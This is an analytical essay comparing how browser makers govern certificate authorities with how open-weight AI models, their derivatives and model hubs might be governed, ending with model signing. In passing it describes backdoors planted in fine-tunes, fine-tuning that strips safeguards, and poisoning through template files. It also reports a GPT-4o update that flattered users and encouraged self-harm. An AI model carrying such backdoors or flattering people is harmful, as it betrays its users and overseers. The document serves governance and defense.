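# What browser security governance can teach the governance of open-weight AI models

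## How browsers and open-weight model ecosystems are organized

A web browser is a program that fetches pages from the internet and displays them. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. In both cases people depend on strangers, such as the unfamiliar companies whose sites they visit or the people who altered the models they run.

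Browser makers have had three decades to work out how to deal with bad actors. They decide which organizations may vouch for a website's identity, which add-ons to distribute, how researchers should report security flaws, and when to switch off a feature that has become unsafe. Developers who release weights, legislators, and companies that run model hubs (sites that host and distribute models) now face similar decisions about open-weight models and their modified versions. How much of the browser makers' practice could they copy?

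No established literature makes the full comparison between browsers and open-weight models. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recalls a company's attempt to own the "front door to the web" and sees the same thing happening with AI. That parallel is about competition, and most of what browsers can teach about the security of open-weight models has to be inferred.

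### Browsers: a few companies set the defaults

Browser makers write the browser and ship its updates. Websites serve the pages. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue the digital certificates that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real website and not an impostor. Extension developers write add-ons such as ad blockers and password managers. Users normally install these from the browser maker's own catalog, the extension store, but see very little of how the whole system works.

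When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents its certificate. An intermediate certificate authority (CA) has usually signed it, and a root CA vouches for the intermediate. The browser follows this chain to the root CA and checks whether it is in the root store, a list that comes with the browser or operating system. If it is, the page loads; otherwise, the user gets a warning. The security executive Lenny Zeltser recounts in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* that the original design relied on each CA to do its job, and that browsers began enforcing the industry's rules after CAs repeatedly failed.

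Browser makers can enforce rules against CAs, even though CAs are independent businesses, probably because of defaults and automatic updates. This is an inference from how the software works, not a finding from a study. A browser comes with a list of trusted CAs, and a user who wants a different list has to know that it exists, find it and edit it. Updates install themselves, so the maker can change the list on almost every machine. If Google drops a CA from Chrome's list, most visitors to websites with that CA's certificates start to see warnings, the websites' owners switch to a competitor, and the CA runs out of customers. Google needs neither a court order nor the CA's consent to do this. An extension developer loses its audience in much the same way if the store refuses its add-on, and a website that relies on an old feature has to do without it once the browsers drop it.

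This works because so few companies make the browsers that people use. *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on traffic data from the network company Cloudflare, gives Chrome 68.6% of human web traffic from July to September 2026, Apple's Safari 17.8% and Microsoft's Edge 6.9%, a total of 93% for three companies. Sources differ on Chrome's exact share, but it is too large for websites to ignore Google. Cloudflare's data put Chrome at about 68% of desktop traffic, while EMARKETER's *Chrome market share Trends & Statistics*, using data from the analytics firm StatCounter, puts it at 73.7% of desktop browsing in September 2025.

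### One base model and its descendants

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, an example from the open-weight ecosystem. IBM trained the model and put it on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. At the time of the study's snapshot, it had 146 descendants over five generations, many made by outside developers. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, so most of the family traces back to two people or teams who retrained the model and shared the result.

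The general word for such a descendant is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains them further, merges them or quantizes them. Borrowing only the architecture or the code doesn't count. The steps from developer to user look like this:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A developer trains and tests a base model and publishes its weights | The developer |
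| Hosting | A hub stores the files, shows a page about them and serves downloads | The hub |
| Fine-tune | Someone trains the model further on new data, which changes its weights | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| Adapter | Someone trains a small set of extra weights that loads on top of the base | The same people, at lower cost |
| Merge | Someone combines the weights of two or more models into one | Anyone with the weights |
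| Quantized copy | Someone stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on smaller machines | Anyone with the weights, often a volunteer |
| Local runtime | A program loads the file and runs the model on the user's own computer | The user, who also picks the program |

A model can go through these steps in any order, skip some and repeat others. The hub's information about a model's history comes mostly from the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the pages that describe each model, the uploader can name the base model in a metadata field, and the hub's software then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. Users also have many programs to choose from for running models. Hugging Face lets visitors filter models by program and lists sixteen, including llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio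 and vLLM.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, describes this as an unbundling of control in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. With a closed model, one company trains the model, hosts it, updates it and decides who may use it. With open weights, the developer controls testing and the decision to release; the hub controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on files and what access restrictions it enforces; and whoever builds a product on the model controls what data and tools it can reach. Buytaert would give each of them legal duties that match what they control. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, divides the roles similarly and warns that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities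 can go unmet. No party in either account has a position like Google's on the web.

The model hub Hugging Face comes nearest, at least by size. More than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the September announcement of the planned purchase. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Few of these models are widely used. According to a Hugging Face report summarized in the same article, 85.6% of them have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads.

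Derivatives are also concentrated around a few sources. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's figures, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them based on Qwen. Many users therefore get a version of Qwen from someone other than Alibaba.

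### How far open models trail closed ones

The importance of governing open-weight models depends on what they can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared them with closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's servers, on tasks involved in attacking computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

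The two ends of that range come from different tests. The first used 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and because a model can stall on one if it plans poorly over long tasks, as well as if it lacks hacking skill.

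*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later data analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, places the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. That could mean the gap has stopped narrowing, or only that Epoch AI's index measures something slightly different from AISI's tasks. The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days before. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months.

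AISI regards the gap in cyber ability between closed and open models as time to prepare. Within months, a downloadable model may be able to do what the best closed models can do today, without the monitoring and account bans that apply to closed models. AISI doesn't promise that this pattern will hold. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI can't tell from its GLM-5.2 results whether open models will repeat them.

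### Why nobody can call the weights back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and whose release the company cannot reverse.

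Downloading an open-weight model puts a copy of its file on the user's disk, where a local runtime can load it without contacting the developer or the hub. The developer therefore can't see what people ask the model, close a misuser's account or delete the file. Any safety filters that come with the model are separate software, which the user can leave out. Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards inside the model, and Casper and colleagues note that people have published thousands of text models altered for that purpose. If the hub takes a model down, new downloads from that hub stop, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it or post it elsewhere.

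Patching fails for a related reason. A developer can publish a corrected model, but it is a separate file alongside the original. On Hugging Face, the developer can fill in a field that adds a link to the new version on the old version's page, but this does not update copies people have already downloaded. A fine-tune carries its own altered copy of the base model's weights, so when the base is repaired, the fine-tune stays unchanged until its maker redoes it on the repaired base.

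Many users would call this a benefit. AISI lists a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw among the attractions of open weights. A hospital that has spent a year validating a model presumably wants the same model next year. The problem is also confined to copies that people run themselves. Partnership on AI points out that a hosting service that also runs models for its customers can monitor their use much as an application developer can.

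### Four tests for whether a browser mechanism transfers

Zeltser attributes the survival of the web's certificate system to observability, short-lived credentials and active enforcement, and argues that these would strengthen any system in which people delegate trust, including package repositories. That may be right for software packages, but it is premature for models, because all three rely on conditions that browsers happen to meet. The four tests below are our own attempt to state those conditions.

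*Most web users pass through a few enforcement points.* A rule needs an enforcement point, meaning software or a service that can refuse to load, list or run whatever breaks the rule. Three browsers carry 93% of web traffic, so a rule they all enforce reaches nearly all web users. Hugging Face can partly enforce rules on model downloads, but there are other hubs, such as ModelScope and Civitai, and people can share a downloaded file by any means. Runtimes could in principle enforce rules too, but there are at least sixteen of them, and a user whose runtime refuses a file can try another.

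*Someone can recall a bad item from machines that already have it.* Browser updates do this routinely. Models on a hosted service also meet this condition, but local copies do not, for the reasons above.

*Outsiders can see violations.* Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without proof of entry in a public log, so anyone can find wrongly issued ones. With open-weight models, outsiders can see only part of what happens. Anyone can inspect a model on a public hub, though Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the 1.86 million models in their dataset had a model card. How people use a model on their own computers leaves no public trace.

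*The user wants the protection.* This is easy to overlook because it is nearly always true on the web. Nobody wants to type a password into a fake bank site. Users can click through many warnings, switch browsers or install software from outside the store, but the protections still work because most people have no reason to bypass them. If users did have a reason, they could use any of these options to avoid the protections.

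Whether people who run open-weight models will accept safety measures depends on who stands to be harmed. In user-side harm, the victim is the user. For example, a company might download a fine-tune that contains a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an earlier contributor planted and that a particular input triggers. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification make this easier for a single bad actor. The company would welcome a check that caught the problem, and the situation resembles what browser makers deal with every day. In third-party harm, the victim is someone else. Casper and colleagues also report that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims are children who never downloaded anything, and the person running the model chose it for what it does, so that person will decline the update, ignore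 the warning and keep the old copy.

Partnership on AI makes a related distinction between product safety, which protects individual users and has to deal with recklessness, and public safety, which has to deal with deliberate misuse. This distinction is based on intentions, which do matter in the cases between the two examples. A careless firm whose chatbot gives customers dangerous advice harms third parties, but it probably doesn't mean to and might welcome a safer version. On the fourth test, such a firm behaves much like the victim of a backdoor.

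A hub that examined only the most popular 1.5% of its models, about 44,000 repositories at the July count, would cover almost every download, and therefore most cases in which a model could harm the person who downloads it. The same effort would do far less to prevent harm to third parties, because one person with one copy of an obscure derivative can cause it.

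## Admitting, auditing and removing certificate authorities

Any CA in a browser's root store can vouch for almost any website. If attackers take over a small CA in one country, they can impersonate a bank in another, and the bank can't protect itself by buying its certificate from a better CA. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes each trusted root as a single point of widespread failure. To manage this risk, browser makers run root programs, each with a team and a written policy for admitting CAs to the root store, checking them and removing those that fail.

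### Applying for a place in the root store

A CA that wants Firefox to trust it applies through the Common CA Database, a shared register of CAs. Mozilla charges no fee and decides through a public process, with discussion on open mailing lists. Under version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy, in force since July 2026, the CA submits its certificates, a public document on how it checks its customers, and a set of audit reports. Mozilla can still refuse without giving a reason.

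Much of the evidence concerns the root key, the secret number a CA uses to sign certificates. An auditor must have witnessed the key's creation no more than five years before the application, and audits must cover the whole period since then. A gap in the audits would matter because a thief could have copied the key without leaving a trace. The applicant must also show that it can issue and renew certificates automatically, by renewing test certificates at least every 30 days.

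Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets similar requirements and adds a general one, that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. If Google revises the policy while an application is pending, the applicant must also meet the new version.

Some of the newer rules apply to CAs that are already in the store. From March 15, 2027, they must all offer automated issuance and renewal. From September 15, 2027, Chrome will normally accept at most two roots from each owner, which leaves attackers fewer keys to target. To prepare for this limit, DigiCert, which sells certificates under five brands, scheduled all five for a move to newer roots in November 2026. Google and Mozilla also remove roots once their keys are 15 years old. Google first proposed seven years and settled on 15 after feedback from CAs, according to its *Moving Forward, Together*.

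Root programs can scrutinize certificate authorities this closely because they deal with few organizations. Kumar, Wang and colleagues, in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, counted 64 owners behind the certificates that Firefox trusted in July 2017. A hub that gains thousands of models a day could perhaps put a few large publishers through a procedure like Mozilla's, but not everyone who uploads a fine-tune.

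### Audits and incident reports

After a CA is admitted, an independent auditor must examine it every year. According to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*, ordinary audit reports give valuable assurance but contain little detail about the specific safeguards and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods that start in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will also require a detailed controls report. This report must describe the CA's systems, list the safeguards, and give the auditor's tests and their results, including any weaknesses. Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as an investigation, and will keep them confidential, so outside researchers will not benefit from them directly.

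They may gain more from a more mundane change in the same policy. By July 2027, the public document describing each CA's practices must be specific enough for a competent outsider to check. Mozilla bans words like "promptly" and "periodically" wherever a CA could reasonably give a number, and CAs must keep old versions online so that anyone can see what changed.

When a CA breaks a rule, it has to publish an incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and answer questions there. Google requires this even if the impact seems small. If the CA misses a deadline for fixing the problem, it has to file a second report about the delay. Google judges a response mainly by whether it gives others the information they need to improve and whether the CA deals with the problem.

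In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp collected more than 1,300 cases of CA failure up to March 2019 and studied 379 of them in detail. The most common type, at 39%, was a certificate with incorrect or badly formed information in one of its fields. Software bugs caused 24%, and ignorance or misreading of the rules caused 18%. In 52 cases, or 14%, the CA knew the rule but put its business first. Some CAs charged customers to revoke certificates whose keys had leaked. A root program also needs sanctions, because better documentation won't fix that kind of failure.

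Only 67 of the 379 incidents came to light because the CA itself reported them. CAs had no general duty to publish such reports at the time, so the share may be higher now. A simple count of incidents is a poor way to rank CAs, because a CA that keeps quiet about its mistakes can look better than one that reports them. DigiCert had the most incidents in the sample, 60, but it also reported 22 of them itself, more than any other CA.

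### What Certificate Transparency made detectable

Until the 2010s, a CA could issue a certificate for someone else's website and the owner might never find out. Certificate Transparency changed this by putting certificates in public logs, whose operators can't alter or delete entries without being detected. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. The browser looks for this timestamp when it checks the certificate. Mozilla treats the draft as a binding promise to issue the certificate, so a draft that breaks the rules counts as a violation by the CA even if nobody finds the finished certificate.

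Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. In 2015, Google found one for google.com issued by Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. Ayer's *What Will Happen to WoSign?* records that Symantec had issued more than 100 unauthorized "test" certificates for 76 domains. (Ayer's company sells a log-monitoring service.) Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate, well before it required other CAs to do so.

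Public logs also let researchers check certificates in bulk. Kumar and colleagues turned the industry's technical rules into 220 automated checks and ran them on 240 million certificates from the logs and internet scans. The share of new certificates with errors fell from 12.4% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. Part of this fall comes from the growth of Let's Encrypt, a free, automated CA. Only 13 of its 37 million valid certificates in July 2017 had errors. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 in 2012 to 23,000 in 2017, even though CAs issued over 40 times as many certificates.

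Small CAs had much higher error rates. Nearly half of the issuing organizations made errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and eighteen made errors in every certificate. Among organizations that had issued more than 100,000 certificates, those with high error rates were more likely to lose browsers' trust. Most small organizations with high error rates were never discussed.

Automated checks have flaws too. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* listed high error rates for seven organizations, but a correction withdrew them because the checking software had bugs. The checks also can't establish whether a CA did the most important part of its job, confirming that its customer controlled the website, so an impostor can hold a certificate with no errors.

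Serrano and colleagues found that the number of incidents per year rose steeply, and took this as a sign of chronic problems at CAs. Better detection seems at least as likely an explanation. Logs and automated checks spread during the same years, while the error rate that Kumar and colleagues measured was falling.

### Choosing a sanction

Browser makers treated DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, most harshly. Attackers broke into it in 2011 and obtained more than 500 unauthorized certificates, including one for google.com that someone used to intercept web traffic in Iran. Nobody learned the full extent of the breach, so browser makers couldn't tell which certificates were unauthorized. Mozilla released an update removing DigiNotar on August 29, and Apple followed on September 9. Browsers then stopped accepting legitimate customers' certificates too, and the company went bankrupt within months.

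Browsers penalized other CAs less severely. After the Turkish CA TURKTRUST mistakenly gave two customers the power to issue certificates, Google took away its right to issue a premium type of certificate in 2013. When the French agency ANSSI issued a certificate that someone used to inspect encrypted traffic, browsers began accepting ANSSI's certificates only for websites under .fr and the domains of French territories. In 2015, the Chinese CA CNNIC let an outside company issue certificates, and that company forged some for Google's sites. Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting new CNNIC certificates but still accepted a couple of thousand others on a built-in list.

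None of these sanctions suited WoSign, another Chinese CA. In 2016, Mozilla discovered that WoSign had put false dates on certificates to get around a ban on the outdated SHA-1 algorithm, and had secretly bought another CA, StartCom. Ayer went through the options while browser makers were still deciding:

- WoSign had more than 100,000 unexpired certificates. Removing it at once would break many websites and might teach people to ignore warnings.
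- The same number made a built-in list impractical.
- It had customers all over the world, so a limit to one country's domains made no sense.
- A cutoff date for new certificates depended on honest dates, and WoSign had already falsified them.

Mozilla and Google chose a cutoff anyway in late 2016, and Mozilla removed the roots the next year. Certinomis, a French CA that browsers still trusted, then signed one of StartCom's roots, which made StartCom's certificates valid again. Certinomis took 111 days to disclose this. Mozilla removed Certinomis in 2019. Google now requires CAs to get its approval before signing for an outside CA in this way.

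Symantec was too big to remove all at once. After it repeatedly issued certificates improperly, Google announced in 2017 that it would gradually withdraw trust in them, a decision that affected millions of websites. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in the spring of 2018 and the rest that autumn. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

The most recent removals mostly followed a long series of smaller failures. *Exploring Browser Distrust*, a post on the certificate-security blog Unmitigated Risk, attributes Google's 2024 decision to drop Entrust to repeated rule-breaking and broken promises to improve. CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates* reports that Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust. In 2025, Google decided to drop Chunghwa Telecom, in Taiwan, and Netlock, in Hungary. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*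 (2025) gives much the same reasons and adds that neither company had made measurable progress after its incident reports.

Unmitigated Risk lists 14 such cases between 2011 and 2024, or about one a year. The list is broad, since it includes TURKTRUST and ANSSI, which lost only part of their rights.

### How date-based distrust works

For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Google used a method that avoids most of the disruption of a sudden removal. Chrome kept their roots but set a cutoff date of July 31, 2025. When a website presents a certificate from one of these roots, Chrome checks the earliest log timestamp that comes with it. Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires if that timestamp is on or before the cutoff date, and otherwise shows the visitor a full-page warning.

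Suppose a website got a certificate from Netlock on July 31, 2025, with a lifetime of 398 days, the longest then allowed. Chrome kept accepting it until early September 2026, which gave the website's owner about 13 months to find another CA. A certificate that Netlock issued a day later never worked by default in an up-to-date version of Chrome, so Netlock lost its new business at once. Google deletes a root once no valid certificates from before the cutoff remain.

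The timestamp comes from the log, not the CA, so a CA can't evade the cutoff by backdating its certificates as WoSign did. Certificate Transparency therefore let browsers punish a dishonest CA without breaking its customers' websites.

This process has gaps. A website could get a new certificate just before the deadline, though Google points out that this only postpones the switch. Companies can override the decision on their own machines. Chrome on iPhones doesn't apply it, because Apple doesn't let Chrome use its own root store there. A CA facing removal also has less reason to follow the rules. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warns that breaking them in the meantime may lead to faster removal.

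Google now also uses cutoff dates for routine removals. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on July 1, 2026, because Google wants roots that serve only websites. Certificates issued before that day remain valid until they expire.

A cutoff date is too slow when attackers may already hold false certificates. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had created eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Chrome blocked the eight keys through a list that updates without a new browser version or a restart. Google then removed one of eMudhra's two roots. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing, according to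 EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

Google set a cutoff date for the other root. eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the business, but the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that the company had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight keys.

Google sometimes makes Chrome reject existing certificates even when no CA has misbehaved. On December 3, 2026, it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting CAs whose keys use P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, on March 15, 2027. Websites with certificates from those CAs have a little over three months from the announcement to replace them, even if the certificates expire later.

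### Why revocation failed and lifetimes are getting shorter

Distrust applies to a whole CA. The web's designers provided revocation for single bad certificates, which lets the CA cancel a certificate before it expires. The CA adds the certificate to a public list or tells browsers it has been revoked when they ask.

The remedy depends on the browser getting an answer. Over three weeks of tests by Kumar and colleagues, the query services of 73 organizations, about 10%, failed every time. Refusing to open a page without an answer would block many honest websites, so browsers generally opened the page anyway. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can exploit this by blocking the query.

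CAs have also been reluctant to revoke certificates. Industry rules give them 24 hours in the most serious cases and five days in most others, but the customers who need the certificates pay the CAs. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found that a software bug had led it to skip a required check on about three million certificates. Although it has no paying customers, it left more than a million of them in place at the deadline because revoking them would have broken working websites.

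In July 2024, DigiCert found a flaw in how it had verified some customers' control of their domains and had 24 hours to revoke about 83,000 certificates. One customer obtained a temporary US court order against revoking its certificates, and DigiCert gave some customers several more days.

In December 2024, Mozilla proposed finding such weak points before an emergency by having each CA revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days, once a year (Wilson 2024, *MRSP 3.0*). Roman Fischer of the CA SwissSign replied that the company's contracts didn't allow revocation merely as a test and that customers could sue. Others asked why a CA with millions of certificates should revoke as few as one with hundreds. Mike Shaver, who supported the idea, answered that revocation had become so painful that CAs were putting their customers' convenience above web security. He conceded, with the DigiCert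 case in mind, that even a clear contract might not stop a judge from granting an initial order.

The policy left out the random revocations. Since September 2025, CAs have had to warn customers about the deadlines, require them by contract to cooperate, and keep a mass revocation plan that they test every year. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* lets them test it with a simulation or a discussion exercise. Such a test may show whether the CA's staff know what to do, but it can't show whether a hospital can replace a certificate in five days. Mozilla grants no exceptions to the deadlines, but the penalty for repeated, poorly justified delays is vague: it "may include removal."

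Shorter lifetimes avoid some of these problems because a bad certificate soon expires even if nobody revokes it. CAs and browser makers have agreed to cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Websites will have to renew so often that most will automate the process, which should also make emergency replacements easier. Date-based distrust will work faster too. With a 47-day limit, the last Netlock certificates would have expired in mid-September 2025, almost a year earlier than they did.

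Forty-seven days is still plenty of time for an attacker, so browsers will continue to need emergency blocks like the one against eMudhra's keys.

### Copies of Mozilla's list

Many programs other than browsers need a list of CAs to trust, but few of their makers can run a root program. Ma and colleagues collected 619 versions of the root stores of ten operating systems and software libraries, some going back to 2000. Apple, Microsoft and the programming language Java ran their own root programs. All the others, including Android, several versions of Linux and the programming tool NodeJS, copied Mozilla's list.

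None of the root stores that copy Mozilla's kept up with it. The table covers two CAs that Mozilla removed for urgent security reasons and shows how many days later other root stores removed them. It includes Microsoft, which makes its own decisions, for comparison.

| Root store | CNNIC | Certinomis |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 131 | 430 |
| Debian and Ubuntu | 256 | 332 |
| NodeJS | 271 | 109 |
| Amazon Linux | 571 | 630 |
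| Microsoft | 944 | Still trusted after 607 days |

The copies also lost information. Mozilla's list can attach conditions to a CA, such as a cutoff date or a rule that it is trusted only for email. Most copies were plain collections of certificates, which could include or omit a CA but could not record these conditions.

In 2020, Mozilla added a cutoff date for twelve Symantec roots to its list. Debian and Ubuntu couldn't copy the date, so they removed eleven of the roots. That broke software that relied on them, including a Microsoft tool for installing program components, which had been using the roots for a purpose Mozilla never approved. After many complaints, Debian put the roots back with full trust. NodeJS skipped that version of Mozilla's list, so it also missed the removal of two unrelated roots, one from a CA that had broken Mozilla's rules.

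The study dates from 2021, and Chrome, which then mostly used the operating system's list, has since launched its own. Still, the copies of Mozilla's list are the part of the certificate system that most resembles open-weight models. Mozilla can publish a correction but can't make anyone adopt it, and a developer who fixes a base model has the same problem with its fine-tunes. The record suggests that even competent, well-meaning maintainers may take a year or more to adopt a correction, and that they may drop any warning or condition that their own format can't represent.

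### Discretion and its critics

Critics of root programs complain that trust is all or nothing, because a CA that serves one town's offices can vouch for every bank in the world. Browser makers can partly address this by restricting a CA to certain domains, as they did with ANSSI, or to certificates issued before a certain date. Mozilla has also stopped accepting new roots that cover both websites and email, so a CA now needs a separate root for each. But a CA in good standing can usually still vouch for any website, and software that uses a simple copy of the root list can't apply these restrictions.

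Enforcement has also been uneven. Microsoft trusted CNNIC for almost five years after Google and Mozilla stopped accepting its new certificates. Ma and colleagues found 30 roots that only Microsoft trusted, including 11 whose operators had tried and failed to get them into Mozilla's store. Browser makers also seem to treat large certificate authorities more leniently, since they hesitate to break 100,000 websites.

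Some root programs also have a possible conflict of interest. Google, for example, runs both a root program and its own CA, whose roots appear in Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*. Serrano and colleagues argue that concentrating power in a few root programs contributed to some of the incidents they studied.

Google and Mozilla defend their discretion. Google's policy is to consider the context of each incident before acting, and Mozilla reserves the right to remove a root at any time and for any reason. Both rely on openness to keep this power in check. Incident reports are public, Mozilla announces removals for misconduct, and a CA can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders.

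In the debate over delayed revocation, several participants wanted more predictable consequences. Matt Palmer argued that employees who push for compliance inside a CA have a weak case if they can say only that something bad might happen, and that they would have a much stronger one if Mozilla were certain to remove the CA.

But automatic penalties could make CAs less willing to report their own failures. Serrano and colleagues suspect that CAs already conceal deliberate violations because the consequences could be too harsh. Mozilla faced this problem in 2012, when Trustwave admitted that it had sold a company the means to intercept encrypted traffic. Other CAs were probably doing the same, and punishing the first to admit it seemed unfair. Mozilla gave every CA two months to stop or face sanctions.

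## Verifying who published a model and what it was made from

The closest thing to a root program for models would be a list of trusted publishers that a hub or runtime could check before recommending or loading a file. The list only works if software can verify who published the file. Model signing is the nearest equivalent of a website's certificate. It ties a set of files to a publisher and makes later changes detectable.

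### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how publishers and users should apply it:

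1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. A release usually includes configuration files as well as weights, and one manifest covers them all.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which sits in a separate file and leaves the model untouched.
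4. A public log records the signature. This happens when the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, gets a certificate that soon expires, and signs with it, so there is no long-lived key to steal.
5. The user's software checks the signature and confirms that the signer is someone the user trusts. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. CoSAI recommends doing this after the download and again just before loading the model.

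The log works much like Certificate Transparency, because publishers can watch it for signatures they didn't make. But it is optional, since the standard also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates without a log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google and OpenSSF have built a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for data scientists. Elsewhere, progress looks slow. The standard's main signing tool was still labeled "alpha" in its October 2025 release, according to Sigstore's listing, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Casper and colleagues found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin in the technical reports on ten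 of the most widely adopted open-weight models of 2025. One of the ten was NVIDIA's, so a developer may sign its models without saying so in its technical reports.

Some publishers sign only a model's weights, but the files released with them, such as templates that format the user's messages, also affect what the model does. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files that signing the weights alone does not stop. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would block the attack, but open hubs rarely do so.

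Experience with software suggests that most people won't sign anything unless a platform does it for them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined about 870,000 code changes and found valid signatures on 33%. GitHub automatically signs changes that people make on its website. Without those changes and the ones made by bots, the share fell to 9.65%.

The Kaggle prototype signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that model authors keep their usual upload tools and that access controls limit who can sign for an organization.

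This convenience weakens one of the guarantees. CoSAI argues that signing removes the risk of a malicious or hacked hub altering a model. That is true if the publisher signs before uploading. If the hub runs the login service and does the signing, an attacker who controls the hub could sign altered files in anyone's name. The public log would still show the signature, but the publisher would have to monitor the log to notice it.

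### One chain of models, signed at every step

NeuralPipe-7B is a merge of two fine-tunes of a Mistral AI base model. Suppose everyone involved had signed their releases, and a volunteer then made and signed a quantized copy of the merge.

| Release | What the signature proves | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral published these exact files | That the model behaves safely |
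| Fine-tune | The fine-tuner published these files and named Mistral's model as the parent | That the fine-tuner started from Mistral's model and added no backdoor |
| Merge | The maker published these files and named two parents | That nothing else went into the merge |
| Quantized copy | The volunteer published these files and named the merge as the parent | That the volunteer converted the merge faithfully |

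Mistral's signature covers only Mistral's files. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the fine-tuner has to sign the result. CoSAI suggests linking the signatures in a chain, where each maker checks the parent's signature and includes that information in a new signed statement. The user of the quantized copy then has statements from four or five parties, any of whom could be lying. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the problem with quantized models a "verifiability gap".

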